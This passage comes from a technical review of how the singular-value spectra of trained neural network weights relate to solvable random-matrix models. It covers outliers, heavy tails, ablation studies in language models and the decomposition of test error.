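Martin and colleagues find the long-time limit by assuming that the dynamics eventually stop depending on the early part of training and that the noise matrix converges. The equation then has an explicit solution. With weight decay, the trained S tends to the matrix in the static law, except that only its m largest eigenvalues can stay above zero, where m is the number of hidden units. For m ≥ d, the equations for δ and the cutoff are identical to those of Erba and colleagues, who derived them in a different way.

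The result also covers students with fewer than d hidden units, for which the earlier argument could not rule out poor local minima. If the number of hidden units, m, is at least the rank of the minimiser, gradient flow reaches the same S as with d or more hidden units. If m is smaller, the student keeps only the largest eigenvalues. For example, if the student has 0.35d hidden units and the target has rank 0.3d, then given enough data the student's spectrum has a learned bulk and a narrow spike near zero from the 0.05d largest eigenvalues of the noise.

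In simulations, mostly at d = 100, the measured spectra agree closely with these predictions. The derivation is not rigorous, because the assumption about long times and the replacement of the inputs by Gaussian matrices along the whole training path are both unproved. During training, the average squared distance from the final S falls as 1/t³ if m exceeds the rank of the minimiser, but only as 1/t if m is below it, so a narrow student may still be far from the static law when training stops.

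In simulations without weight decay, with 0.7d hidden units and a target of rank 0.5d, the final error below the interpolation threshold depends strongly on the variance of the initial weights. Above the threshold this dependence disappears, and Martin and colleagues conjecture that training then ends at the static law in the limit of vanishing weight decay. A similar dependence on the initial weights appears in the linear model when there are fewer samples than dimensions, because in both cases the data leave some directions undetermined and the initial noise stays in them.

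### One gradient step

In a network with a hidden layer, the first gradient step is much easier to analyse than later ones. The gradient for the hidden weights W is then nearly a matrix of rank one, so that

W₁ ≈ W₀ + cηaβᵀ,

where η is the learning rate, c is a constant, a contains the initial output weights and β is a direction computed from the training data. This is a result of Ba and colleagues from 2022, which *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) restates before turning to the second step. To leading order the learned spike does not depend on W₀, so the standard BBP formulas apply. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) uses this to replace the trained network with random weights plus one spike.

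The matrix of hidden-unit outputs can have more outliers than the weights, because the activation function turns βᵀx, the projection of an input x on β, into a nonlinear feature that contains powers of βᵀx. According to *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023), more of these powers appear as outliers when the learning rate is larger. For example, a learning rate of n^0.29 gives two outliers in the outputs, although the weights have learned a single direction.

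Sampling noise affects the weights at the first step too. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) shows that if this step uses a number of samples proportional to d, the bulk of the updated weights is no longer the same in all directions.

From the second step on, the gradient has more than one important direction, and some later outliers are unrelated to the target. An outlier in a trained network therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned a feature. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few samples, can create outliers in directions orthogonal to the teacher's, even when every step uses fresh data.

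### Learned directions that depend on the initial weights

After the first step, the learned directions depend on the initial weights, so the usual BBP threshold, which assumes independence, can be wrong. Suppose training adds c(W₀v)vᵀ to a square noise matrix W₀ whose bulk ends at 2, where v is a unit vector. The vector W₀v has length close to 1, so c is the strength of the spike. The sum equals W₀(I + cvvᵀ), which has an outlier once c exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A spike independent of W₀ would separate from the bulk only above c = 1, where the outlier of W₀(I + cvvᵀ) is already at 2.31.

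Lauditi and colleagues solve the general problem with dynamical mean-field theory at two levels. They first describe training by following a typical neuron and recording the average similarity between the learned vectors and the vectors' average response to small changes in the signals that pass through the initial weights. They then use these averages to calculate the singular values.

For any position z outside the bulk, the averages and the Marchenko–Pastur transform at z define a square matrix with four rows for every learned spike. There is an outlier at z exactly when the determinant of this matrix is zero. For one independent signal, the corresponding condition is s·g(z) = 1. The amount of computation grows as the cube of the number of spikes, which increases with every training step.

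For deep linear networks in which the number of samples, the width and the input dimension grow in proportion while the number of outputs C stays fixed, the theory predicts that the bulk of the spectrum keeps its initial Marchenko–Pastur shape throughout training and that C outliers emerge from it. Each training step adds C spikes, but the spikes from different steps lie almost in the same few directions, so the number of outliers does not keep growing.

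By contrast, the bulk shrinks in Park and colleagues' model because their student has as many outputs as W has rows. The gradient W − uvᵀ therefore has full rank and removes initial noise from every direction. With C outputs, each gradient has rank at most C, which is too low to affect the bulk in a fixed number of steps, so limited data can shift the outliers but cannot create a sampling-noise bulk. If the number of outputs grows with the width, a single step already changes the bulk, which fits the spectra of language models better.

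The step at which an outlier emerges also depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. Lauditi and colleagues find that outliers emerge at nearly the same step at all widths under μP, a scaling rule designed to let networks of any width learn features at the same rate. Under the older neural-tangent scaling, the step varies strongly with width. The theory assumes a fixed number of steps while the dimensions grow, so it does not cover very long training.

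### Small learning rates and unchanged spectra

A network can fit its training data without any visible change in its spectrum. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained two-layer networks with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 samples of dimension 1,000. The architecture and the teacher were the same in all runs:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Spectrum after training |
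|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | Unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 0.1 | Unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 22 | Bulk with one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail |

A learning rate of 5 is small here because the network's outputs are divided by the square root of the width, which makes the gradients small. Wang and colleagues proved that full-batch gradient descent with a small learning rate fits the training data without changing the limiting spectrum. The network then behaves like a kernel method. With the large learning rate, the spectrum has an outlier whose singular vector aligns with the teacher's direction.

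Every run used the same number of samples, but the spectra ranged from unchanged to heavy-tailed, so a formula that depends only on the data and the target cannot describe all four. The static law avoids this problem because weight decay and convergence to a minimum make the result independent of the optimiser.

### Heavy tails caused by the optimiser

One common explanation for heavy tails is the randomness of SGD. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) models the gradient noise as equally strong in all directions. In this model, random changes to a matrix make its singular values repel each other, which spreads out the spectrum. The paper's formula for the final density captures the shape of the measured tail but predicts far too few large values. The paper attributes this shortfall to real gradient noise being stronger in some directions than in others. The predicted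 density also falls off like a Gaussian at large singular values, so it does not have a true heavy tail.

Unequal curvature of the loss could also produce a power-law tail. In a rough calculation by Park and colleagues, strong gradient noise makes the weights fluctuate most along directions where the loss is nearly flat, with variance proportional to 1/h² for curvature h. If the density of curvatures near zero is proportional to h^β, the density of large eigenvalues x of the fluctuation matrix is proportional to x^(−(3+β)/2). They present this as an illustration, not a derived law.

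Gradient noise is not necessary, however. Kothapalli and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few large full-batch steps can first create an outlier and later turn the bulk into a heavy tail. Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, measured how many steps this takes in 330 full-batch runs of a two-layer network. With Δ₁ for the distance between the outlier and the bulk edge after the first step, the number of steps until a heavy tail appears is roughly proportional to

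Δ₁^(−0.63) d^0.77.

Doubling the initial gap thus shortens the wait by about a third, and doubling the dimension lengthens it by about 70%. The fit explains 68% of the variance among runs that developed a heavy tail. Adam produced heavy tails, and so did AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay. Plain gradient descent did not produce them at any of the learning rates tested, although Kothapalli and colleagues had obtained heavy tails with it.

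Liu also proved that Adam's update rule alone is not enough to produce a heavy tail. If every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, the updates also have rank one and can only strengthen a single outlier. A heavy tail requires updates that spread over many singular directions. In the experiments, the updates spread this way before the tail appears, but no theory yet derives this spreading from the data.

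The main runs used n = 4d samples, so dimension and sample size always grew together. The exponent 0.77 therefore combines their effects. Separating them would require runs that vary n at fixed d.

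## How well do the predicted spectra match those of real trained networks?

The solvable models predict the kinds of features seen in real spectra, but rarely their numerical values. Many real weight matrices have a bulk with outliers, and some have long tails. But the bulk usually looks like a remnant of the initial weights, which the static law for converged networks does not include. The law also predicts how the spectrum changes with sample size, whereas most measurements on real networks vary something else, such as the batch size.

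### The 5+1 phases of training

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced much of the vocabulary for the spectra of real networks. They computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW for layers of image and language models, most of which other groups had trained and released. For each layer they kept the shape parameter of the Marchenko–Pastur law at its true value, adjusted the variance, and chose the best fit to the bulk by eye. They then sorted the spectra into five phases and one degenerate case, the "+1":

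| Phase | Eigenvalues of WᵀW | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur law fits all of them | Any layer before training |
| Bleeding-out | A few lie just past the edge of the bulk | Part of the LeNet5 spectrum |
| Bulk+spikes | Clear outliers lie well outside a Marchenko–Pastur bulk | LeNet5 |
| Bulk-decay | The edge of the bulk dissolves into a tail | AlexNet, first fully connected layer |
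| Heavy-tailed | No Marchenko–Pastur curve fits, and the density decays slowly | AlexNet, second and third fully connected layers |
| Rank collapse | Many are zero | A small network with extreme weight decay |

LeNet5, a digit classifier from 1998, comes closest to the model of noise plus a few signals. In one of its layers, a 2,450-by-500 matrix, the bulk of the eigenvalues ends near 3.5, a few lie between 3.5 and 5, and clear outliers reach about 25. In AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, the bulk has no visible edge.

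Martin and Mahoney fitted power laws x^(−a) to the large eigenvalues of 24 layers from image models and 82 from language models. More than 80% of the exponents a lay between 2 and 4. An eigenvalue density x^(−a) corresponds to a singular-value density ν^(1−2a), which decays more steeply, so an exponent of 3 for the eigenvalues becomes 5 for the singular values.

To move a single network through the phases, they trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and reduced the batch size from 500 to 2. The spectra changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. The training set stayed the same, so the experiment does not test the effect of sample size. Reducing the batch size also changes more than the gradient noise, since a batch size of 2 means 250 times as many steps per pass through the data as one of 500.

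As the sample grows, the attention layer studied by Boncoraglio and colleagues goes through stages that share some names with Martin and Mahoney's phases, but in a different order. Rank collapse comes first in the solvable models, when data are scarcest, but last in Martin and Mahoney's account, where it results from too much regularisation. The cutoff can explain both, because it is large whenever weight decay is strong relative to the amount of data. Martin and Mahoney's random-like phase has no counterpart in the solvable models, because a network that has converged under weight decay keeps nothing of its initial weights.

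Evidence from smaller networks supports the view that trained weight matrices are mostly random. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), Thamm, Staats and Rosenow examined a network with three hidden layers and concluded that a large fraction of the weights stays random during training, while the learned information is in relatively few large singular values and the corresponding singular vectors.

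### Transformers depart from noise at both ends

Staats and colleagues studied three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, and found that departures from the Marchenko–Pastur law depend on the type of matrix. Attention-output matrices, which combine the results of the attention heads, stay close to the law, while query matrices have larger outliers. The departures also vary with depth. In Pythia, the value matrix of block 20 has many more large singular values than that of block 2, and its strongest outliers emerge late in pretraining.

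The feed-forward layers of BERT and Pythia also have singular values below the lower edge of the bulk. To test whether the values at either end of the spectrum are connected with the data, Staats and colleagues compared each matrix's right singular vectors with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. In one feed-forward matrix of BERT, the largest overlap between a singular vector and any eigenvector exceeds 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and is much lower inside the bulk. For a random direction in this 768-dimensional space, it would be only about 0.1.

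In Pythia, the directions with large singular values already align with the data after 1,000 training steps, while those with small ones gain most of their alignment much later. Olsen and colleagues also found an early change at the upper end of the spectrum. After 200 batches of SGD, there are more values near the upper edge than the Marchenko–Pastur fit predicts.

These overlaps show that training has adapted the weights to their inputs, but some outliers may not be features of the task, because a direction in which the inputs vary strongly can receive a large weight for other reasons.

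### What happens when parts of the spectrum are removed

Setting singular values to zero and measuring the loss in performance tests whether a network uses them. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size, divided them into ten equal groups, and removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type. They measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well:

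- Removing the largest tenth causes a large increase for every type of matrix.
- In query, key and value matrices, the effect shrinks steadily towards the smaller values.
- Attention-output matrices are less sensitive overall.
- In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth does more harm than removing groups from the middle.

Fine-tuning makes the small singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of them from BERT before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed within the variation between random seeds. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed them after fine-tuning instead.

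Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, measured the attention weights of eleven models and removed parts of the spectrum in four. They scored the models on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning):

| Model | Removed singular values | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
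|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All outliers | 0.81 → 0.26 | 0.63 → 0.27 | 0.82 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA-1-7B | Random bulk values, 75% as many as there are outliers | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Random bulk values, as many as there are outliers | 0.76 → 0.71 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | The same, in value matrices only | 0.82 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.78 |
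| Random guessing | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Removing the outliers leaves Mistral close to guessing, while removing bulk values from LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 does much less damage. But Dewage and colleagues never removed both parts from the same model, and they used only one random draw of bulk values. The bulk also may not be only noise, because removing about 7,000 bulk values reduces MMLU accuracy to chance in the last LLaMA row.

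A bigger problem is the definition of an outlier. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix, the standard edge formula then classes a singular value as an outlier if its square exceeds twice the median square. In a square matrix of pure noise with singular values from 0 to 2, this threshold is 1.14. About 31% of the singular values exceed it, and they account for 72% of the sum of squares. The reported figures for LLaMA-2's query matrices are 37% and 88%, so most of these "outliers" could be part of an ordinary noise bulk.

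The same threshold distorts comparisons between matrices of different shapes. Dewage and colleagues count 1,392 outliers per value matrix in LLaMA-2 and only 219 in LLaMA-3. The LLaMA-3 value matrices have a quarter as many rows because several query heads share each value head. For pure noise of these two shapes, the formula would give about 1,290 and 140 outliers, so most of the drop could come from the change of shape.

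Removing the same number of singular values does not mean removing the same amount of squared weight, either. In Mistral, the outliers hold between 44% and 88% of the squared weight, depending on the type of matrix, while the bulk values removed from LLaMA-2 held only about 7% to 11%. The experiment shows that roughly the largest third of the singular values is essential, but it does not show that learned structure begins at the Marchenko–Pastur edge.

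Even in a well-designed experiment, a drop in accuracy after removing singular values shows only that the network uses the corresponding directions, not that it learned them. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values, and it reached 46% accuracy. When they removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers, accuracy fell to chance. The same removal in a fully trained network lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%. Later layers can depend on the details of a random matrix, so removing part of that matrix can lower accuracy even though none of it was learned.

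### Few outputs and many outputs

Lauditi and colleagues found that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the Marchenko–Pastur bulk stays in place for thousands of steps while a few outliers leave it. Networks with 256 channels behave much like those with 2,048. But on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, the bulk shifts left and a tail grows beyond its upper edge. The change is even stronger in language models trained on 4 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text.

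Their explanation is the number of outputs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while the language models choose among about 50,000 tokens and have hidden layers at most 1,536 units wide. In a linear network, the first gradient step adds a multiple of

G B* Hᵀ

to the weights. B* is the target matrix, with one row per output, H describes how the earlier layers transform the input, and G describes how the later layers carry the error back. The number of outputs limits the product's rank, so a step with ten outputs leaves the bulk in place, while one with more outputs than hidden units can change every singular value.

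At initialisation the three matrices are independent, so free probability gives the spectrum after one step, which is generally no longer a Marchenko–Pastur law. Lauditi and colleagues have not extended the calculation to later steps, when the layers become correlated. In a nonlinear network, the number of outputs does not strictly limit the rank, because different inputs activate different units.

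ImageNet and C4 are also much larger and more varied than CIFAR-10, so comparing these datasets does not isolate the effect of the number of outputs. A new bulk can also form without many outputs. The quadratic network has only one output, and its whole spectrum changes when it is trained to convergence with a number of samples on the order of d².

### A rival law with weaker repulsion

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) proposes a single family of curves for all the phases. It starts from the repulsion between eigenvalues. In a symmetric Gaussian matrix, the joint probability density of the eigenvalues contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair, so two eigenvalues rarely lie close together. This repulsion comes from the randomness of the eigenvectors, so the eigenvalues of a random diagonal matrix, whose eigenvectors are fixed, do not repel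 each other.

Hodgkinson and colleagues assume that training restricts the eigenvectors and therefore weakens the repulsion. For N eigenvalues, they replace each factor by

|λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N).

An unstructured matrix has κ = N and a diagonal one has κ = 0. As N increases, the spectrum tends to the Marchenko–Pastur law if κ grows without limit, and to the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur law if κ approaches a finite value. The term "high-temperature" comes from physics, where repulsion between particles matters less at high temperature.

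The new law has no upper edge. From their formulas, its density at large eigenvalues x is proportional to

x^(κ/(2γ) + κ/2 − 1) e^(−bx),

where γ is now the law's shape parameter, between 0 and 1, and b is a positive constant. Because of the exponential factor, the tail is not a true power law.

Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted these curves to a fully connected layer of the small AlexNet, trained with batch sizes from 1,000 down to 5. Every run reached a training loss below 0.01, so the spectra do not differ simply because some networks fitted their training data better. The random-like, bleeding-out and bulk+spikes spectra correspond to κ = ∞, with any outliers described separately. κ is 5.5 for the bulk-decay spectrum, 1.9 for the heavy-tailed spectrum and 0.001 for the rank-collapsed spectrum.

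With γ = 0.3255, the value for the Marchenko–Pastur curves in the same comparison, the exponent of x in the tail formula is about 10, 2.9 and −1 for these three fits. x raised to this exponent decreases as x grows only in the third fit. According to this fit, the spectrum labelled heavy-tailed therefore has an essentially exponential tail.

Hodgkinson and colleagues' law describes real spectra that the Marchenko–Pastur law cannot, but κ is fitted to each spectrum after training. The theory does not predict that a batch size of 5 should give κ = 0.001, or how κ should change with the number of samples. The law is also derived for a network's final layer, under an assumed distribution for its input features, so using it for other layers is an extrapolation. The static law predicts the effective noise and the cutoff without fitting, but only for networks with a known target.

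### The overall shape settles early

In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked the singular values of weight matrices during the pretraining of GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum to remove the overall scale, and found that most of the change in the spectrum's shape happens early. Language models usually see each piece of text only once or a few times, so a longer run also means more data, and one might expect the shape to keep changing throughout pretraining if it depended strongly on sample size.

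In the smallest model, the per-step change in this normalised spectrum peaks at about 0.01 and drops to about 0.0001 after roughly 1,000 steps. By then the validation loss has fallen from about 10 to 4, and it falls slowly afterwards. The weights continue to move far from their values at step 1,000, so the singular vectors must be changing.

The slowdown occurs partly because the weights grow, so a step of a given size changes their proportions less. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to prove that the spectrum stabilises in a simplified transformer.

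Their main evidence that the shape is close to final is the cosine similarity between the current and final lists of singular values, which is not sensitive to outliers. If the largest singular value of a 1,000-by-1,000 noise matrix rises from 2 to 4 while the others stay the same, it becomes a clear outlier, but the cosine similarity between the old and new lists is still 0.998. The early settling of the overall shape is therefore compatible with the late outliers and late changes in small singular values that Staats and colleagues found in Pythia.

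### Changing only the amount of data

The most direct test of the solvable models would be to train the same network on samples of different sizes and compare the full spectra with the formulas. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes close to this test on an artificial task with a single teacher direction. It tracks the matrix of hidden-unit weights, with each unit's weights multiplied by its output weight, for training sets of 80 to 200,000 examples. The weights look random with small training sets, but with the largest set, one singular value dominates and the rest are close to zero. The theory predicts this progression for one strong feature, but the data and the teacher in the experiment are as artificial as those in the theory.

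In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020), Martin, Peng and Mahoney compare GPT with GPT2-small, which has the same architecture but was trained on more and better data. The comparison cannot separate the effects of data amount and data quality because both changed together.

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, analysed 360 translation models, systematically varying the amount of data, model size and optimisation settings. They wanted to find quantities that track test performance, so they reduced each spectrum to summary numbers such as a fitted tail exponent. An exponent cannot show whether a second bulk has separated from the first, or whether the noise bulk has narrowed as predicted. None of these three studies tests how the static law depends on sample size in a real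 network.

### Why a similar shape can have different causes

The static law assumes that nothing remains of the initial weights, but training often stops too early for this. In *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, Garbers and Oh (2026) gave GPT-2-style models different starting spectra and trained each for 90,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. Training only partly overwrote the starting spectra. If weight decay works as in AdamW and the learning rate is constant, these settings multiply the initial weights by about e^(−2.7), or 7%. A decreasing learning rate would leave more of them.

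The resulting models had similar validation perplexities, between 21.7 and 22.2, despite their different spectra. Garbers and Oh also compared eleven released GPT-2-style models in several languages and found similar trends with depth, such as fewer singular directions accounting for most of the weight in the final layers. The models share an architecture but not a training corpus, which suggests that some spectral features depend more on the architecture and training procedure than on the data. The optimiser is one possible cause, since Wang and colleagues obtained spectra ranging from an unchanged bulk to a heavy tail on the same data.

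For attention, the theory predicts the spectrum of a single head whose query and key matrices are identical. Real models have several heads with separate query and key matrices, and weight decay acts as a nuclear norm on the product of each head's two matrices. Measurements usually cover only the query matrix, with all heads stacked. In LLaMA-2-7B, this matrix has 4,096 rows, 128 for each of 32 heads. Its singular values mix the heads, so even a head that followed the predicted law exactly would not be recognisable in them.

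When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the cutoff and the fitted label noise also differ between directions. A broad or uneven bulk could therefore be ordinary sampling noise rather than a sign of many learned features. The static law leaves out this effect because it assumes Gaussian inputs with equal variances.

When spectra are fitted by eye, the number of outliers depends heavily on where the bulk edge is placed. Martin and Mahoney describe the same layer of their small AlexNet, averaged over ten runs, as a bulk with nine outliers or with eighteen, depending on which part of the curve they fit best. Tails are even harder to fit by eye because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a straight line on a log-log plot can come from a lognormal or exponential-type distribution as well as a power law. They find that power laws with an exponential cutoff are a comparatively robust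 alternative.

A short tail makes these distributions almost impossible to tell apart. In one layer of InceptionV3, an image classifier, the plausible positions for the edge were about 5 and 10, and the largest eigenvalue was about 30, so the supposed power law covers less than a factor of ten in eigenvalue. Its fitted exponent, 5.3, is outside the range of 1.5 to 3.5 in which Martin and Mahoney consider their estimator reliable.

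### The match, feature by feature

The table compares real networks with the static law for quadratic networks and attention. A match would be "quantitative" if the law predicted the measured values, and "qualitative" if it predicted only the kind of feature.

| Feature | Static law | Real networks | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and low rank | A fixed share of singular values is exactly zero | Most single matrices have full rank, but weight decay lowers the rank of attention products | Qualitative for products, absent for most single matrices |
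| Shape of the bulk | A noise band set by sample size and label noise | Close to Marchenko–Pastur in some layers, reshaped in others | Absent |
| Outliers | Strong features separate from the noise as data increase | Outliers are common and align with the data | Qualitative |
| Tail | Features of many different strengths produce a tail | Long tails are common, with uncertain form and cause | Qualitative |
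| Small singular values | Zeros or leftover noise | Some lie below the bulk and affect performance | Absent |

The zero singular values are the simplest part of the prediction to check. Of Martin and Mahoney's 24 layers from image models, only six had a smallest singular value close to zero, and no layer was missing more than 15% of its eigenvalues. None of the 82 language-model layers had lost rank. In the quadratic network, by contrast, about 40% of the singular values are zero even with plentiful data. Small values would not contradict the law if training stopped before they reached zero, so this mismatch tests the assumption of convergence more than the effect of weight decay.

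The bulk gives a sharper test. In a square matrix, the singular values of random initial weights are densest near zero, whereas the continuous part of the static law thins out there. So if a square matrix still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, as Pythia's attention-output matrices nearly do, its bulk cannot be the sampling noise of the static law. Such a bulk agrees quantitatively with the theory of random initial weights once the variance is fitted. There is not yet a formula to compare with the reshaped bulks of language models.

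Calculating where outliers should appear requires knowing the target's features, their strengths and the label noise. These are known in a solvable model but not in a language model, so finding outliers in a language model's spectrum confirms the general mechanism but not the predicted thresholds.

A tail in the spectrum is even harder to attribute to one cause. It can come from a target with features of many strengths, from the optimiser, or from weaker repulsion between eigenvalues.

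The small singular values suggest that training changes the weights in ways that depend on their initial values, which the static law leaves out. Suppose W₀ is a noise matrix with four times as many rows as columns, so that its singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5. If training halves the matrix's response to one input direction v, the result is W₀(I − ½vvᵀ), and one singular value drops to 0.41, below the bulk. A signal independent of W₀ could only create an outlier above the bulk. In a square matrix the bulk already reaches zero, so no outlier can appear below it. This fits the observation that small outliers appear in the rectangular feed-forward matrices of BERT and Pythia and in Llama's rectangular key and value matrices.

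## Can test error be read from the spectrum?

In the quadratic network, anyone who knows the number of samples and the label noise can calculate the test error from the trained spectrum. If the target has few features compared with d, the noise bulk of S ends at 2δ − τ, and the share of zero eigenvalues determines the ratio τ/δ. These two measurements give the effective noise δ, and the error is

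E = 2αδ² − Δ/2,

which is the relation between error and noise from the state-evolution equations, solved for E. No test data are needed. Real networks have no such formula, so researchers have looked for simpler signs of quality, above all the exponent of a heavy tail.

### Three sources of error

Defilippis and colleagues split the error of the quadratic network into parts that correspond to parts of the spectrum. Their formula applies when the number of learned features is small compared with d. With weak weight decay, the cutoff lies inside the noise band (τ < 2δ), and the student learns the features whose strength sᵢ exceeds δ. Each produces an outlier at ℓᵢ = sᵢ + δ²/sᵢ − τ. The error is then approximately the sum of

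- learned noise: δ²K(τ/δ);
- hidden features: (1/d) Σ sᵢ², summed over features with sᵢ < δ;
- inaccuracy of the learned features: (1/d) Σ [(sᵢ − ℓᵢ)² + 2ℓᵢδ²/sᵢ], summed over features with sᵢ > δ.

As before, K(c) is the integral of (y − c)² over the part of the standard semicircle density above c. (The paper prints the last term without the factor 2, which its own equation for the error requires. It also includes a smaller correction for features near the edge of the bulk.)

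The learned noise is the second moment of the bulk, meaning the bulk's contribution to the average squared eigenvalue. None of it belongs to the target, so all of it is error. A hidden feature adds its full squared strength to the error because the student has learned nothing about it. For a learned feature, (sᵢ − ℓᵢ)² is the error in its size, and 2ℓᵢδ²/sᵢ is the error in its direction, which follows from the squared overlap 1 − δ²/sᵢ². For example, with δ = 1 and no cutoff, a feature of strength 2 appears at 2.5 and contributes (0.25 + 2.5)/d = 2.75/d, compared with 4/d if it were hidden.

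When τ is larger than 2δ, the bulk and its error disappear. The student then learns only features whose outliers rise above the cutoff.

For attention, Boncoraglio and colleagues derive the same three terms, multiplied by a constant that depends on the softmax and the label noise. They add them to a saturation error that remains even with unlimited data. A fourth term, the mismatch, can appear because the student's scores may have the wrong overall scale. It is proportional to

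(average squared eigenvalue of S* + δZ after the cutoff) − (average squared eigenvalue of S*).

Its coefficient measures how much the test error changes when all scores grow slightly. If the scale factor η already minimises the error, the coefficient is zero. When weight decay is weak and the number of samples is below the interpolation threshold, the student fits the noisy labels exactly, which gives η = 1. The best scale is smaller when the labels are noisy, so learned noise that enlarges the scores increases the test error further. Beyond the threshold, η moves to its best value and the saturation error falls.

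### More outliers and a larger error

Each outlier in these models corresponds to a learned feature, so one might expect more outliers to mean a lower error. A target with features of many strengths shows why this can fail. Defilippis and colleagues use a power law, sᵢ = √d i^(−γ) with γ > 1/2, and find eight phases depending on sample size and weight decay. Take d = 10,000, γ = 1, Δ = 0.5 and vanishing weight decay. Solving the equations with the three-part formula gives approximately (entries are rounded):

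| Sample ratio α | Outliers | Learned noise | Hidden features | Inaccuracy | Total error | Error with the noise bulk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 48 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 240 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.015 |

The last column is for a student trained with enough weight decay to put the cutoff at 2δ. Between α = 0.05 and 0.1, the number of outliers rises from 48 to 60, but the error rises from 0.19 to 0.30. The learned features become more accurate over this range, and all of the increase in error comes from the bulk.

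The bulk's contribution grows because the student fits every label exactly below the interpolation threshold. More samples require more fitted parameters, and once the strong features are in use, the student can only get these parameters from noise directions. The cutoff therefore drops further into the noise band. Let t = 2 − τ/δ be its distance from the upper edge in units of δ. For small t, the share of noise directions above the cutoff is proportional to t^(3/2), and their average squared eigenvalue to δ²t². Matching the number of fitted parameters to the number of samples makes t^(5/2) proportional to α. Since δ² falls as 1/α, the second moment of the bulk grows as

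δ²t^(7/2) ∝ t ∝ α^(2/5).

The upper edge of the bulk, δt, shrinks at the same time, as α^(−1/10). A narrower bulk can contain more learned noise because more of its singular values are non-zero.

Near interpolation, even the number of outliers falls, from 60 at α = 0.1 to 51 at α = 0.2 in the table. This happens because the large error raises δ, and the noise hides features that the student had learned from fewer samples.

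For n between d and d², with label noise and weak weight decay, Defilippis and colleagues find that the error scales as

(n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ)) + (n/d²)^(2/5).

The first term comes from the features that do not exceed the noise. About (4n/(Δd))^(1/(2γ)) features do exceed it, and summing the squared strengths of the rest gives the term's power of n/d. The second term comes from learned noise. At the interpolation peak, the error grows as λ^(−2/3) as weight decay weakens. For n well above d², the error falls as d²/n, because the remaining bulk has a second moment of about δ²/2 and δ² is close to Δd²/(4n). For γ = 1, quadrupling the number of samples halves the error on the first branch and quarters it on the last.

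These rates depend on the assumption that the limiting equations hold even far below d² samples, which has not been proved. Boncoraglio and colleagues make the same assumption for attention and obtain the same exponents.

### Why the best weight decay removes the noise bulk

Every feature with strength above δ produces an outlier above 2δ, so a cutoff at exactly 2δ removes the noise band without removing any of these features. It does lower each outlier. Compared with no cutoff, the error of a learned feature changes by

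(4 − 8δ/sᵢ)δ²/d.

This is zero for a feature of strength 2δ and negative for weaker ones, whose outliers the noise pushed too far out. For very strong features it approaches 4δ²/d. Without a cutoff, the bulk adds about δ²/2 to the test error, so removing it helps if there are fewer than about d/8 learned features. This rough estimate is close to the exact limit of d/9 found earlier for a random target.

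Removing the bulk also lets more features emerge, because a smaller error means a smaller δ. At α = 0.2 in the table, this raises the number of outliers from 51 to about 119 and cuts the error from 1.3 to 0.03.

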